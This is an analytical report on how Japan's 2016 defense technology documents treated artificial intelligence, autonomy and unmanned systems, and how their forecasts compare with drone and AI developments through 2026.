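# AI and Autonomy in Japan's 2016 Defense Technology Strategy and Technology Outlook

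## The 2016 documents and how they set priorities

On 31 August 2016, Japan published three documents about the technology it wanted for its armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, over roughly the next 20 years. The Ministry of Defense issued the *Defense Technology Strategy*, which covers aims and policy, and a research and development vision for future unmanned equipment, mostly aircraft. The ministry's equipment agency, the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, issued the *Fiscal Year 2016 Medium- to Long-Term Technology Outlook*, a forecast of which military technologies might become feasible and when.

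The agency (ATLA) was then less than a year old. The ministry had set it up on 1 October 2015 by merging its Technical Research and Development Institute, its Equipment Procurement and Construction Office, and parts of its internal bureau and of the military staff offices. One body would now handle equipment from research through production and maintenance to disposal. The ministry wanted it to deal with a harsher security environment, faster-moving science and a backlog of equipment policy questions. ATLA's first stated policy was to keep Japan's technology a step ahead. The others were to improve its project management of purchases, cooperate with other countries on equipment and strengthen the domestic defense industry.

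The Strategy and the Outlook exist in both Japanese and English. The originals are *防衛技術戦略* (2016), by the Ministry of Defense (防衛省), and *平成２８年度 中長期技術見積り* (2016), by the Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (防衛装備庁). The English translations are loose and in places wrong. For example, the English Outlook describes foreign countries testing "laser guns" where the Japanese has railguns, and lists "long-range reduction" for missiles where the Japanese calls for longer range. Where the two versions differ, the Japanese is more reliable.

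### The Strategy's goals and reasons

The ministry set two goals. The first was technological superiority, meaning technology that other countries lack. The ministry expected this to strengthen defense directly and to protect Japan from technological surprise. Its example of such surprise was the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which shocked the United States. It also expected superiority to give Japan bargaining power, since a country with something to offer can take a leading part in joint development projects. The second goal was to produce superior equipment effectively and efficiently, which meant meeting the operational needs of the Self-Defense Forces while holding down costs over the equipment's whole life. The ministry treated the goals as mutually reinforcing, because building good equipment produces know-how that helps make later equipment better.

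The ministry chose a 20-year horizon because some equipment takes up to 20 years to go from research on its components to mass production. Japan's main defense planning document of the time, the National Defense Program Guidelines, looked about ten years ahead. The ministry hoped that the technology it built up under the Strategy could serve as a foundation for later Guidelines.

The Ministry of Defense began its case for the 2016 strategy with North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, China's rapidly growing activity in the East and South China Seas, and Russia's military modernisation. It also noted that China was developing new ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons, stealth fighters, unmanned aircraft, anti-satellite weapons and its own navigation satellites.

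The ministry then discussed the US Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort begun in November 2014 to preserve the American military lead through new technology. The two earlier offsets relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on stealth aircraft and guided missiles in the 1970s. The ministry noted that the United States was paying companies and universities to develop military uses for advanced science, and was researching high-power energy weapons, autonomous weapons and high-speed strike weapons.

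Money was short as well. Both documents refer to severe finances, and ATLA adds that Japan had fewer and fewer young people. Meanwhile civilian technology was advancing quickly. The ministry stopped short of declaring that it had overtaken military technology. It wrote that the two were merging, that it could no longer research everything itself, and that fields such as robotics and artificial intelligence were becoming hard to handle with the methods it used for conventional equipment. It admired the way private firms built one quick prototype after another to try out technical and operational ideas. (The English version has "business ideas", which loses the point: the ministry wanted soldiers and engineers to experiment together.)

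The ministry needed a rule for dividing its limited money. It should keep investing in fields where Japan already led, to stay ahead. It should spend enough to remain competent in fields where Japan did not lead but would be at a clear disadvantage later if it let its skills lapse. Where private companies were investing their own money, the ministry could save its funds, follow their progress and use the results. This is a sensible rule, but the Strategy does not list which technologies belong in each category. The detailed choices are in the Outlook, and ATLA made them using a different method.

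*防衛技術戦略、中長期技術見積り、研究開発ビジョンの概要*, a short overview of all three documents by the Ministry of Defense (防衛省), describes a cycle of knowing, developing and protecting technology. The Outlook is part of the knowing stage, and a research and development vision is part of the developing stage. Each vision gives a concept and research roadmap for one kind of equipment that might become important within 15 to 20 years. The 2016 vision covered unmanned aircraft.

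### From 13 functions to 57 technologies

A ministry directive of 2015 requires the head of ATLA to draw up an Outlook, in principle every five years. For the 2016 edition ATLA started from a survey of technical trends and from policy the government had already adopted: the National Security Strategy and the Guidelines, both of December 2013, and a strategy for the defense industry of June 2014 (June 2016 in the English version, another slip). Out of these it drew 13 functions and capabilities to emphasize:

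1. warning and surveillance
2. information functions (gathering, analysing and sharing intelligence)
3. transport
4. command and control, with communications
5. security of the surrounding sea and airspace
6. response to attacks on islands
7. response to ballistic missiles
8. response to guerrillas and special forces
9. response in outer space
10. response in cyberspace
11. response to large-scale disasters
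12. international peace cooperation
13. more efficient research and development

ATLA matched this list against the Guidelines, and every item except the last has a counterpart there. So ATLA began with missions the cabinet had already chosen and worked back to the technology, which left no obvious way to include a technology that served none of those missions.

For each of the 13, ATLA listed the capabilities the Self-Defense Forces would need. It then broke these into detailed functions, such as information gathering, precision attack or protection, and identified the fields of technology each function would need. This produced 18 fields, from ground robots, fighter aircraft and ships to medicine, cyber defense and logistics. Within each field, ATLA looked for the component technologies that advanced research could realistically supply. The English version of this process is confusing because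 the translator mistook the circled numerals that label the steps for quantities, so the text describes ATLA deriving "two" technology fields for each item.

The component technologies fall into two classes. The 57 future equipment technologies are those ATLA could link to a kind of equipment, and each has an estimate of when researchers would fully understand its technical problems. The 21 technologies with future potential, which ATLA calls examples, are still in basic research but might greatly improve existing equipment or make new kinds possible. Most of these have a remark on progress, such as "partial demonstration stage", instead of an estimated year.

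Command and control, the fourth function, shows how the steps connect. ATLA's reasoning was that joint operations by the army, navy and air force depend on it, and that communications on the islands and data links between the services needed strengthening. It derived three detailed functions: information sharing, operational decision support and defense against electronic attack. For decision support the relevant field is command and control equipment. What ATLA wanted there was a way to fuse readings from several sensors, or intelligence collected beforehand, into something that helps a commander decide. (The English version has a mix-up at this point too, since the paragraph on information sharing names decision support by mistake.)

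The final catalogue lists this need as number 46, decision-making support technology. The system would pool sensor data over a fast network, pick out targets and help the commander judge and give orders in time. It should also let ships, aircraft and ground units engage a target together. ATLA saw fusing the data in real time as the main difficulty and expected researchers to solve this in about 5 to 10 years. It put artificial intelligence that might speed up the same work in the other class, without a date.

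### How ATLA arrived at four directions

To find the overall pattern, ATLA drew a grid with the detailed functions along one side and the technology fields along the other, and entered in each cell the number of passages in its analysis that linked the two. Decision support, for instance, comes up under four of the 13 functions (information, command and control, security of the surrounding sea and airspace, and ballistic missiles), so ATLA had several occasions to link it with command equipment. ATLA identified four tendencies from the grid. It then weighed these against technical trends and Japan's strengths, citing a survey of research by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a government funding body, and settled on four directions.

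| Direction | ATLA's reasons | Technologies it had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned | Fewer young people; "dangerous, dirty, dull, deep" missions; safety of personnel; freedom from the limits a human on board imposes | Autonomy, control of groups of machines, power sources |
| Smart and networked | More advanced autonomy; fast processing of large amounts of information; resistance to cyberattack | Artificial intelligence, communications linking many separate systems |
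| High-power energy | An enemy with greater numbers; fighting on where ammunition is hard to resupply | High-power lasers and microwaves, electromagnetic pulse munitions, and defenses against all of these |
| Better existing equipment | Improvements that help present as well as future equipment | Materials, sensors, missile components |

ATLA defines "smart" as gathering information with information technology and having advanced computer control and processing. "Networked" means that several different systems work together over data links.

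The count is a weak basis for setting priorities. It measures how often ATLA's staff mentioned a technology, which may not reflect how much difference the technology would make or what it would cost. The text also repeats a passage on long-range missiles for shooting down radar planes and tankers almost word for word under two of the functions.

Unmanned systems score well partly because they have so many uses. By a reading of the Japanese text, they come up under nine of the 13 functions. Directed-energy weapons come up under only four but still got a direction largely to themselves, so the priorities probably also depended a good deal on judgement about where military technology was heading. It may matter that the American research the ministry had cited in the Strategy included both high-power energy weapons and autonomous weapons.

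### What the dates mean

The dates in the Outlook, which ATLA offers for reference, mark when researchers could be expected to have clarified the main technical problems (the Japanese verb is 解明, to elucidate), provided that the necessary research takes place. Development and acquisition of a finished system would come later. An estimate of 5 to 10 years for decision-making support therefore meant that engineers might understand how to fuse sensor data in real time by sometime between 2021 and 2026.

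The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency's English version blurs the difference between clarifying technical problems and solving them. It translates the same Japanese verb as "clarified" in the passage on decision support and "resolved" in the paragraph just before it, on communications. It also says that technology for four-legged robots will be "available in 10 years' time", while the Japanese says only that researchers could clarify problems such as control algorithms and autonomous functions by then.

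Most of the forecasts are now due, even by the latest date each one gives. Of the 57 future equipment technologies, 40 have estimates that end within about ten years, or by 2026. The longest estimate, 15 to 20 years, is for sensors that can detect explosives under clothing.

The Outlook also does not commit the ministry to buy anything. ATLA states that the document records no decisions on building up the country's defenses, and that the ministry will decide on research and development projects later. ATLA meant it as a guidebook for the ministry to use in planning research, proposing new equipment to the services and writing visions like the one on unmanned aircraft. It also hoped that publishing the Outlook would encourage others outside the ministry to develop technologies ATLA could use.

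### How the first Outlook had fared

ATLA's predecessor, the Technical Research and Development Institute, compiled the only earlier Outlook in fiscal year 2006 and used it to plan research. That edition covered only research the institute undertook on its own initiative, and it relied heavily on the then-current idea of warfare organised around information networks. The 2016 edition also covers technologies that the services might request, and gives much more room to space and cyberspace.

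About nine years later, ATLA found that some technologies had advanced as expected, some further and some less. It named batteries and other power storage, hybrid power, and devices that amplify human strength as successes that had progressed greatly and become national strengths beyond defense. It listed these right after noting that some technologies had exceeded the forecast, so it probably meant batteries as an example, though it did not say so explicitly.

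The disappointments are more instructive. Digital watermarking, which hides identifying marks in files, had become a commercial product, but its military uses had fallen short of expectations. Superconducting motors had reached a practical level, but research on superconducting electromagnetic propulsion for ships had made little headway. The watermarking case in particular should have worried the ministry, because the Strategy depends heavily on borrowing from civilian industry.

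The review is too thin to show how far to trust the new estimates. ATLA names a handful of technologies but does not count hits and misses or compare any of the technologies with the date the 2006 forecasters had set, if they set one. Some of the old entries carried over, but watermarking did not. Power storage is first on the 2016 list of technologies with future potential, and superconducting propulsion, now in the form of a cooled electric motor, is third. In the closing pages, ATLA acknowledged that estimating technology 20 years ahead was getting harder and committed to keep updating the Outlook as needed from fiscal year 2017.

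## How the 2016 documents treated artificial intelligence

The Ministry of Defense mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) only once in the Strategy, listing it with robotics and information and communication technology among the fields that had outpaced the ministry's usual methods of development. In the Japanese text, the ministry looks only a few years ahead in these fields, and engineers and operators (the people who would use the equipment) work as one team.

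The ministry thought that copying private firms' rapid prototyping might lead to equipment with features that no earlier equipment had. It also said it was indispensable to try out new ways of operating with the operators present. This makes sense for AI, because it is hard to fully specify software that picks targets out of video until an operator has used an early version and found where it fails.

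The Ministry of Defense promised only to "consider" (検討) measures for joint development and closer work with outside specialists, and it specified no budget, office or deadline. Elsewhere in the Strategy, the ministry described the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which the Pentagon had set up to connect with civilian technology companies, but it proposed no Japanese counterpart.

### What ATLA wanted AI for

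Most of the 2016 material on AI is in the Outlook. ATLA did not define AI there or name any method, such as machine learning or neural networks, so the uses it listed are the best guide to what it meant by the term.

The two broadest aims, more advanced autonomy and faster information processing, fall under the "smart and networked" direction. Each of the other passages applies one or both aims to a particular kind of equipment.

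The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA) expected AI and "cognitive computing" in the onboard computers of ground robots to let them carry out a wider range of tasks by themselves. Cognitive computing was a fashionable term at the time, used heavily by IBM, for systems meant to learn and reason somewhat as people do. ATLA's English version garbles this passage. It suggests that AI will expand its own range of tasks, and it attributes longer battery life to AI. In the Japanese text, the longer running time comes from better batteries.

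ATLA hoped that AI would improve support for commanders by speeding up information processing, including target detection and identification. This use overlaps with the catalogue's dated entry on decision-making support (number 46), which does not mention AI.

ATLA discussed AI as a threat only in cyberspace. It worried about new kinds of attack that used AI, and wanted defenders to use AI to work out an effective response and carry it out automatically. The English version describes AI-enabled attacks as already "emerging". The Japanese wording is weaker, listing them among threats that cause concern.

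ATLA also gave dates for many technologies that engineers would now call AI, but did not use the term for them. These include robots that recognise and track suspicious targets, humanoid robots that plan their own actions, and algorithms that use statistical analysis to extract useful intelligence from public material on the internet. ATLA also foresaw unmanned aircraft that would learn air combat from mock fights. It seems to have reserved the term "artificial intelligence" for something more general.

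### Why AI had no date and automatic cyber defense did

AI has its own entry, "Artificial intelligence/cognitive computing", which is number 12 in the list of 21 technologies with future potential. Automatic response to cyberattacks is number 40 among the 57 future equipment technologies.

| | AI and cognitive computing | Automatic response to cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| What it would do | Improve data processing, give unmanned aircraft the ability to judge, improve intelligence analysis and support for operations | Respond to a cyberattack automatically |
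| Where ATLA would use it | Unmanned equipment, modelling and simulation, decision support, cyber | Cyber |
| Expected benefit | Faster and more accurate information gathering and judgement | Less work for personnel |
| Estimate | No date; "Promotion of research for practical use" | About 10 years |

In the last row of the table, ATLA normally recorded how far a technology had come. It put 15 of the 21 technologies, including brain–machine interfaces and quantum cryptography, at the "partial demonstration" stage. Its entry for AI reads more like an intention to encourage research that would lead to practical use, and ATLA did not indicate how close that use was.

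AI has no date because ATLA gave dates to technologies it could tie to a kind of equipment and a definite technical problem, and AI in general had neither. Researchers might clarify the technical problems of a method for containing an intrusion on a military network, but there is no point at which they could be said to have done so for AI as a whole. The missing date does not mean that ATLA thought AI was especially remote. Only one of the 21 entries, on new materials, has a range of years.

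Still, technology number 40, for which ATLA gave a 10-year estimate, depends on AI, for which it gave no estimate. ATLA's Japanese text calls for "counter-AI technology" (対人工知能技術) that would outdo the attack, which the English version simplifies to "AI technology to overcome the attacks". The summary table does not mention AI under number 40, so someone using only the table could easily miss that the 10-year estimate assumed considerable progress in AI.

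### How the cyber estimate turned out

ATLA wanted software that would automatically analyse a network's accumulated logs and detect an attack, and any damage, at an early stage. The software would then have to stop the damage spreading while keeping the network running. These two aims conflict, because the surest way to contain an intrusion is to disconnect the affected machines, and on a military network those machines may be carrying orders or radar data. The main problem ATLA expected researchers to clarify was the algorithm for responding.

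The Technology Outlook apparently treats automatic response as the hardest of its eight cyber technologies. The only timeframe it gives for automatic response is "about 10 years", or roughly 2026. The ranges for the other seven, which include training environments, detection of tampered hardware and protection of weapon systems against attack, all begin at five years or sooner.

The threat is real in 2026, with attackers using AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, to break into computer systems with little human direction. Defenders can use AI systems to read logs, recognise signs of an intrusion, and propose or carry out a response. ATLA forecast an understanding of the main technical problems, and by that standard its estimate looks about right.

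The aim of outdoing the attacker's AI is different, because attackers can often use the same models as defenders, and each improvement on one side changes the problem for the other. ATLA partly recognised this. It noted that methods of attack change every year and that research had to be able to respond to new ones immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a single date for clarifying the problem. General progress in AI does not show that the Self-Defense Forces have a working system of this kind, and the estimate was not a promise that they would.

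ATLA also missed an important use of AI, finding weaknesses in software. Finding and exploiting such flaws has since become one of the things AI systems do best. ATLA planned to look for unknown weaknesses in its own systems through penetration testing, in which testers imitate an attack, and fuzzing, in which they feed a program large amounts of faulty data and watch how it behaves. It expected this to take 5 to 10 years and did not mention AI. One passage in the English version appears to connect AI with the search for weaknesses, but the Japanese connects it only with the response.

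### A priority or a means to other priorities

AI was arguably a priority in its own right. ATLA named it in one of its four directions, and the ministry identified it as one of three fields that required a new way of working. Entry 12 also gives AI an unusually wide range of uses, in unmanned equipment, simulation, command and cyber defense. Most of the other technologies with future potential would improve only one or two kinds of equipment, such as ships or sensors. In the passages on cyber defense, ATLA treated AI as something Japan would need because its opponents might have it.

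There is a stronger case that AI was a means to other priorities. Wherever ATLA mentioned AI, the purpose was to make machines more autonomous, speed up processing, support commanders better or respond faster to attacks. AI was not one of the 18 technology fields, so it had no separate entry in the grid ATLA used to identify its priorities. AI also lacked a research and development vision like the one for unmanned aircraft.

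The omission of AI from the chapter on future work is further evidence that ATLA did not regard it as a priority in itself. In that chapter, ATLA discussed how it would make research more efficient and where it would draw on civilian technology, and it named simulation, 3D printing, cyber and space.

Treating AI as a means kept attention on military uses and made ATLA less likely to pay for research that companies were already doing. But it also divided AI among robots, command systems and cyber defense, and neither document made anyone responsible for identifying software advances that could help all three.

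### Relying on civilian research

The Ministry of Defense saw military and civilian technology merging, and expected that Japan would find it harder to develop excellent equipment if it drew only on its defense companies' technology. It wanted civilian technology to move into military use ("spin-on") and military technology to move into civilian use ("spin-off"). Other ministries funded most of the government's research, so the defense ministry also planned to look for better ways to gather what they knew.

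To borrow civilian technology well, the ministry wanted people with an eye for technology (目利き, "Connoisseur of Technology" in the English version). They would have to know what the military needed, find civilian work that could meet that need, and judge how private investment was likely to shape a field. The ministry admitted it could not train such people quickly and considered drawing on retired members of the Self-Defense Forces and on specialists in private companies, including small firms and start-ups.

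The passage on prototyping suggests that the ministry saw AI as a field where companies would pay for the research and it could follow their progress. That was reasonable in 2016, and the companies did make enormous progress. But the leading AI companies in 2026 are American, followed by Chinese ones. The ministry had justified working with civilian institutes partly by Japan's strength in many civilian fields. In fields where Japan lacks that strength, using civilian technology means depending on foreign suppliers. It also does little for technological superiority, since other countries can often buy the same product.

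### The funding programme and the Science Council

The ministry had one way to fund civilian research directly, the Innovative Science and Technology Initiative for Security (安全保障技術研究推進制度), which it started in fiscal year 2015. The ministry invites proposals from universities, research institutes and companies and funds the best of them. The money is for basic research that might later be useful in equipment, not for developing the equipment itself. ATLA would take promising results further in its own research, and it hoped they would also have civilian uses.

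The programme's budget was about ¥300 million in the first year and ¥600 million in the second. It rose to about ¥11 billion in fiscal year 2017 and has since stayed at around ¥10 billion a year. The programme covers many fields besides AI, so these totals don't measure the ministry's spending on AI.

From the start the ministry tried to reassure researchers about secrecy. In the English Strategy it promises that it "will not restrict disclosure or publication of the outcome". The Japanese wording differs slightly, stating that results will be published (公開する). Both versions give the reason that open discussion among researchers improves basic research. A mistranslation in the English Outlook undermines this reassurance. In the Japanese, ATLA wrote that it would give researchers a place to present their work so that ATLA could find projects its own surveys had missed. In English this became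 a check on whether research "may leak from an investigation", which sounds like a concern about secrecy.

Publishing the results conflicts somewhat with the goal of technological superiority, because foreign researchers can read them too. Any lasting advantage would have to come from ATLA developing the findings further or combining them with military knowledge.

The promise did not satisfy the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists. In its *Statement on Research for Military Security* of March 2017, the council reaffirmed its 1950 and 1967 declarations against research for war and military purposes. It objected that the programme clearly aimed to find technology for future equipment, and that ATLA's own staff managed the progress of the research. It considered this significant government intervention. It asked universities to review whether such projects were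 technically and ethically appropriate.

Freedom to publish addresses the fear that scientists would have to keep their findings secret, but not the council's concerns about who chose the research and what it was for. Publication may even add to another of the council's worries, that others could use the results for purposes the scientists never intended, including attack. The ministry's best reply is that this is true of nearly all basic research, whoever funds it. That is a fair point, particularly about AI, where the same image-recognition method can be used in a hospital or a missile.

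The council's statement was not legally binding, but it influenced universities, whose applications to the programme fell from 58 in its first year to around ten a year by about 2020. The council softened its tone in 2022, when it told the government that it had become difficult to divide research simply into work with and without military uses. University applications then recovered and reached a record in 2025. In June of that year parliament passed a law to turn the council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The law leaves universities to decide for themselves whether to take the ministry's money.

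## Autonomy and unmanned systems: levels, roadmap and results

The 2016 documents are most specific about AI that would control vehicles. The main source is the research and development vision for unmanned equipment (the Unmanned Vision), which a ministry panel compiled under the chief defense scientist of ATLA (防衛装備庁). Most of the dates come from the Outlook.

In both documents, "unmanned" means only that nobody is on board, and someone may still steer the machine by remote control. An autonomous machine works out for itself where it is, what is around it and which way to go. ATLA pointed out in the Outlook that even remotely controlled robots often handle some functions themselves. It also said that the more an aircraft can decide for itself, the less often its operator has to send it commands. Sending fewer commands gives an enemy less to intercept and frees a pilot to lead several aircraft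 at once.

### Why the ministry wanted unmanned systems

Some of the reasons apply to any country. Unmanned systems keep their operators out of danger, can keep working after a crew would tire, and can be small and relatively cheap. The panel thought they suited long, repetitive patrols, areas contaminated by chemicals or radiation, and mine clearance. It also noted that the unmanned share of US military aircraft had risen from about 5% in 2005 to about 40% in 2012, while the Self-Defense Forces had few unmanned systems.

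Other reasons were particular to Japan, which has to watch a huge area of sea and many remote islands around the clock with a shrinking pool of recruits. The panel wanted unmanned aircraft to make up for the limited number of crewed ones, which would work only if the unmanned aircraft depended less on operators. Kuriki's later ATLA presentation, *Toward UAVs Collaborating with Fighters*, makes the comparison with rivals' fleets more clearly, citing the growing numbers of modern fighters and drones around Japan as a reason to strengthen the country's air defense in both quality and quantity.

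The panel also had an industrial motive. European countries had used unmanned demonstrators to test aircraft technology more cheaply than they could with crewed aircraft. The panel hoped similar projects would keep Japanese engineers in practice between crewed aircraft programmes.

### One drone on the autonomy scale

The panel measured autonomy with the Autonomous Control Level (ACL), an 11-step US military scale that runs from level 0, remote control, to level 10, where a machine could replace a human. The panel's roadmap for autonomy research stops at levels 6 to 7. The Outlook does not use the scale, but ATLA's estimates for aircraft autonomy follow nearly the same order, so readers can follow one drone built to accompany a fighter through both.

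A drone at up to level 3 detects faults and changes in its surroundings and determines whether it has to avoid something. At level 4 it also changes its own route and adapts its flight controls. ATLA estimated that this stage would take about 5 years, until 2021. Researchers would test the technology on an optionally piloted aircraft, a converted crewed aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot.

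At level 5, a drone can work in a group. It can keep formation, avoid collisions and refuel in the air because each aircraft tracks the others and adjusts to them. ATLA estimated that this would take about 10 years, and gave the same estimate for navigation without GPS, which an enemy may jam.

The panel reserved levels 6 and 7 for combat aircraft. At level 6 the drone estimates where enemy aircraft are and works with other aircraft against them. One method is "cloud shooting", which links sensors and weapons on different aircraft so that one can fire at a target another has found. At level 7 the drone predicts what the enemy will do within a limited area, assigns tasks to several wingmen and can reassign them as the fight changes. It also carries out air combat manoeuvres, a capability ATLA expected in 15 to 20 years, between 2031 and 2036.

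The scale measures an aircraft's abilities and covers little of what a commander would allow it to do. The panel listed "applying rules of engagement" among the level 4 abilities but did not explain whether the drone would only check its plans against those rules or act on them.

### Why long-range and combat aircraft got the money

The panel sorted unmanned aircraft into five classes.

| Class | Examples | The panel's view in 2016 |
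|---|---|---|
| 1. Portable aircraft ("drones") | Small aircraft that usually stay in sight | Adopt civilian results as they appear |
| 2. Short range, within line of sight | ScanEagle (US), FFOS (Japan) | Few hard problems except advanced autonomy, including swarms; fairly quick to develop when needed |
| 3. Long range, beyond line of sight | Global Hawk (US), Heron (Israel) | In service abroad, but Japan had never built a demonstrator |
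| 4. Combat | Reaper and X-47B (US) | Demonstrators flying in the US, Europe and China; only component research in Japan |
| 5. Special methods of flight | Large airships, solar-powered aircraft | Not yet in service anywhere; work with research institutes |

The panel recommended concentrating on classes 3 and 4, where Japan was furthest behind. Japan could not build a combat drone without first learning to operate a large aircraft beyond the horizon. Civilian companies were improving small drones day by day, so the panel saw little sense in paying for the same work. It also expected the skills from large aircraft to carry over to smaller ones, and to vehicles on land and at sea.

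The Unmanned Vision presents large unmanned aircraft as a route to technological superiority. In English slides about the 2016 documents, however, ATLA put them among the fields where Japan should aim to stay competent rather than lead. It gave directed energy, sensors and materials as fields where Japan might lead.

According to an ATLA summary, researchers would use aircraft that could carry a pilot until about fiscal year 2019, then begin demonstrating a class 3 aircraft, followed by a class 4 one. The panel wanted class 3 technology to reach a practical level in about 10 years. Groups of combat drones would be able to work with crewed aircraft in about 15 to 20 years.

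### Safety and the role of people

The Unmanned Vision discusses safety throughout, chiefly meaning that aircraft should not crash into people or airliners. The panel pointed to Japan's dense population, its busy air routes and a public that expects high standards. It proposed trying new technology on crewed aircraft first and starting unmanned flights mainly over the sea. Engineers would prove that a single unmanned aircraft could fly safely beyond line of sight before they mixed several with crewed traffic. The panel expected new international standards for unmanned aircraft from about 2021 and wanted Japan to supply test data for them.

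Safety in this sense does not cover who decides to use a weapon. The documents describe designs but set no general rule on that question, which the ministry left to later policy. ATLA's Outlook describes combat underwater vehicles that would carry torpedoes and anti-ship missiles and fire them on instruction from the shore or a mother ship. The command link would have to resist jamming and imitation by the enemy. The panel's combat drones would work out tactics for each aircraft and pass them to a human, partly to reduce that person's workload.

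A person stays in command in both cases, but possibly not in close control. Someone who receives a finished plan during combat may have little time to do more than approve it. ATLA also wanted groups of aircraft to achieve tactical goals with minimal instructions from their operators. The panel observed that people were involved in weapons use on the armed drones then in service, but it did not require this of future ones.

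### How the aircraft estimates turned out

The 5-year estimate fell due in 2021. That year, the ministry reviewed a proposed project on drones to accompany fighters. According to the evaluation published by ATLA, the ministry found that Japan had not adequately studied what such aircraft should do or how useful they would be. This doesn't disprove the estimate, which concerned the narrower problem of an aircraft coping with its own faults. But the ministry was still asking basic questions about combat drones five years after making them a priority.

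ATLA held its flight trials in fiscal year 2025. SUBARU designed and built the small test aircraft, flew them in formation, and delivered them in July 2025 (SUBARU, 2025). In October, ATLA flew five of the jets in coordinated manoeuvres while people in a helicopter directed drones by tablet (The Aviationist, *Japan Tests Subaru’s Drones in MUM-T and Autonomous Flight Trials*, 2025).

Older drones follow preset waypoints. In the new system, which ATLA explained at its 2025 symposium, the pilot specifies a condition, such as a position relative to a moving target. The drone then generates possible paths and chooses one that avoids threats and obstacles. ATLA had compared touch panels, eye tracking, buttons and voice commands in a simulator to find controls that would not overload a pilot. The system did not use AI, and the helicopter stood in for a fighter.

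The trials support part of the 10-year estimate, since drones can now fly in formation and respond to changing conditions. They did not show that Japanese drones can refuel in the air or operate without GPS. An American X-47B had already refuelled in flight in April 2015, as Ono (小野圭司), a researcher at the ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, noted in a 2026 lecture, *戦争と技術進歩*. ATLA had acknowledged that aircraft could do this in a limited way, but was forecasting one that would judge its own behaviour.

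ATLA expected autonomous air combat to take longest, a forecast that proved too cautious for the world as a whole. Ono points out that AI won 5–0 in an American F-16 simulator contest in August 2020, four years after the Outlook. Combat drones developed in Australia, Turkey and the United States have since fired air-to-air missiles, finding, tracking and aiming at the target themselves, with a human giving the order to fire. An American research jet, the X-62 VISTA, made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of a combat drone in flight.

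Japan is keeping closer to the 2016 dates. The ministry aims to have a drone that works with its next fighter by about 2035. ATLA described its work on the AI for such a drone in a November 2025 talk, *航空装備研究所における戦闘支援AIの実現に向けた研究の現在*. The AI uses reinforcement learning, fighting many simulated battles and gradually favouring actions that lead to good results. ATLA wants it to make decisions at least as well as a pilot and plans simulator and flight tests through 2030. To collect ideas, ATLA has also run public contests in which people submit AI for simulated air combat. The first drew 569 participants and the fourth about 1,700.

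AI trained in a simulator may perform worse in real flight. ATLA ordered a test drone to measure the difference and planned its first flight for November 2025, according to Army Recognition's *Japan to conduct first artificial intelligence-driven unmanned aircraft flight in 2025*. ATLA said the drone will fly against a simulated opponent, first one against one and then two against two. ATLA also intends to load AI from different companies into the same aircraft and compare them.

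The other difficulty is that nobody can fully predict how the AI will behave. ATLA addresses this with a monitor that runs throughout the flight. If the AI is about to endanger the aircraft, the monitor disconnects it and hands control to a simpler program that engineers have verified in advance. The monitor has to intervene early enough to prevent a crash without repeatedly interrupting the mission. Safety here still means safe flight, much as it did in 2016.

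In an August 2026 call for proposals, ATLA went further than the panel by asking for a drone that could judge and act appropriately when it lost contact with its supervisor, and explain its reasons to a pilot. Industry may reach this capability sooner than the official schedule suggests. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries developed AI to carry out missions, installed it on a drone and flew it within eight weeks, according to MHI's *Successful Flight Demonstration of Mission Autonomy* (2026). It used development tools from an American company, Shield AI, so its speed depended partly on a foreign supplier.

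Japan is buying an American aircraft, the MQ-9B, for long-range surveillance. Shephard's *Japan’s FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline* reports that the fiscal 2027 budget plan supports a purchase of 17. The panel had allowed for this, writing that the decision to develop an aircraft would depend partly on what Japan could buy abroad. But it had valued class 3 mainly as practice for building class 4, and buying finished aircraft provides much less of that practice.

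### Ground and sea

ATLA estimated that most ground robot technologies were 5 to 10 years away, including robots that cope with bad weather and moving obstacles, humanoids for disaster work, and vehicles that drive along the seabed near the shore. It put four-legged robots and teams of scouting robots about 10 years away. It expected military robots to need different technology from self-driving cars, which rely on maps and painted lanes that rough ground does not have.

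These estimates look reasonable or even slow. Ono's lecture includes a picture of a four-legged robot training with Japan's army. In Ukraine, by his figures, unmanned vehicles do 75% of the transport at the front, and in January 2026 Russian soldiers surrendered to one. But people still drive many such vehicles by radio, so their success does not show that the harder problems of autonomy are solved.

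ATLA estimated that it would take about 10 years to develop large underwater vehicles that could work alone for more than a month, and mixed groups of unmanned boats, aircraft and submersibles. Armed underwater vehicles would take about 20 years, partly because launching missiles from them is difficult.

The government now seems to want the armed vehicles much earlier. A draft plan for fiscal years 2027 to 2031 includes about 200 underwater vehicles for tasks such as laying mines and using long-range missiles, according to 香港中通社's *日本未來5年擬購5.2萬台無人裝備* (2026), which relays a report by the Kyodo news agency. If that plan holds, Japan will have them about five years ahead of ATLA's estimate. However, a purchase target is weak evidence about technology and does not show that a large vehicle can already run unattended for a month.

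### Small drones and the war in Ukraine

The Unmanned Vision's decision to leave small drones to civilian industry now looks like its most doubtful part. Ono gives Ukraine's output as 5,000 drones in 2022, 800,000 in 2023 and 4 million in 2025, with 7 million expected in 2026. Small companies, workshops and universities in Ukraine build them cheaply from civilian parts. The panel knew that armed forces already used small drones in large numbers, and ATLA expected them to become a threat that Japan would need to detect and jam. Neither foresaw that a country might fight a major war with them, and cheap, single-use aircraft have no obvious place in the five classes.

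Japan is now trying to catch up. The ministry is considering a target of about 52,000 unmanned systems over five years, according to Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*. The draft includes about 10,000 long-range attack drones, 1,300 anti-ship drones and 7,500 surveillance drones. The ministry also wants large numbers of interceptor drones as a cheaper alternative to surface-to-air missiles, according to Xinhua's *Japan's defense ministry to request record-high budget for FY2027* (2026). The five-year target is little more than 1% of the number of drones Ukraine built in 2025, although many of Ukraine's are much smaller and simpler.

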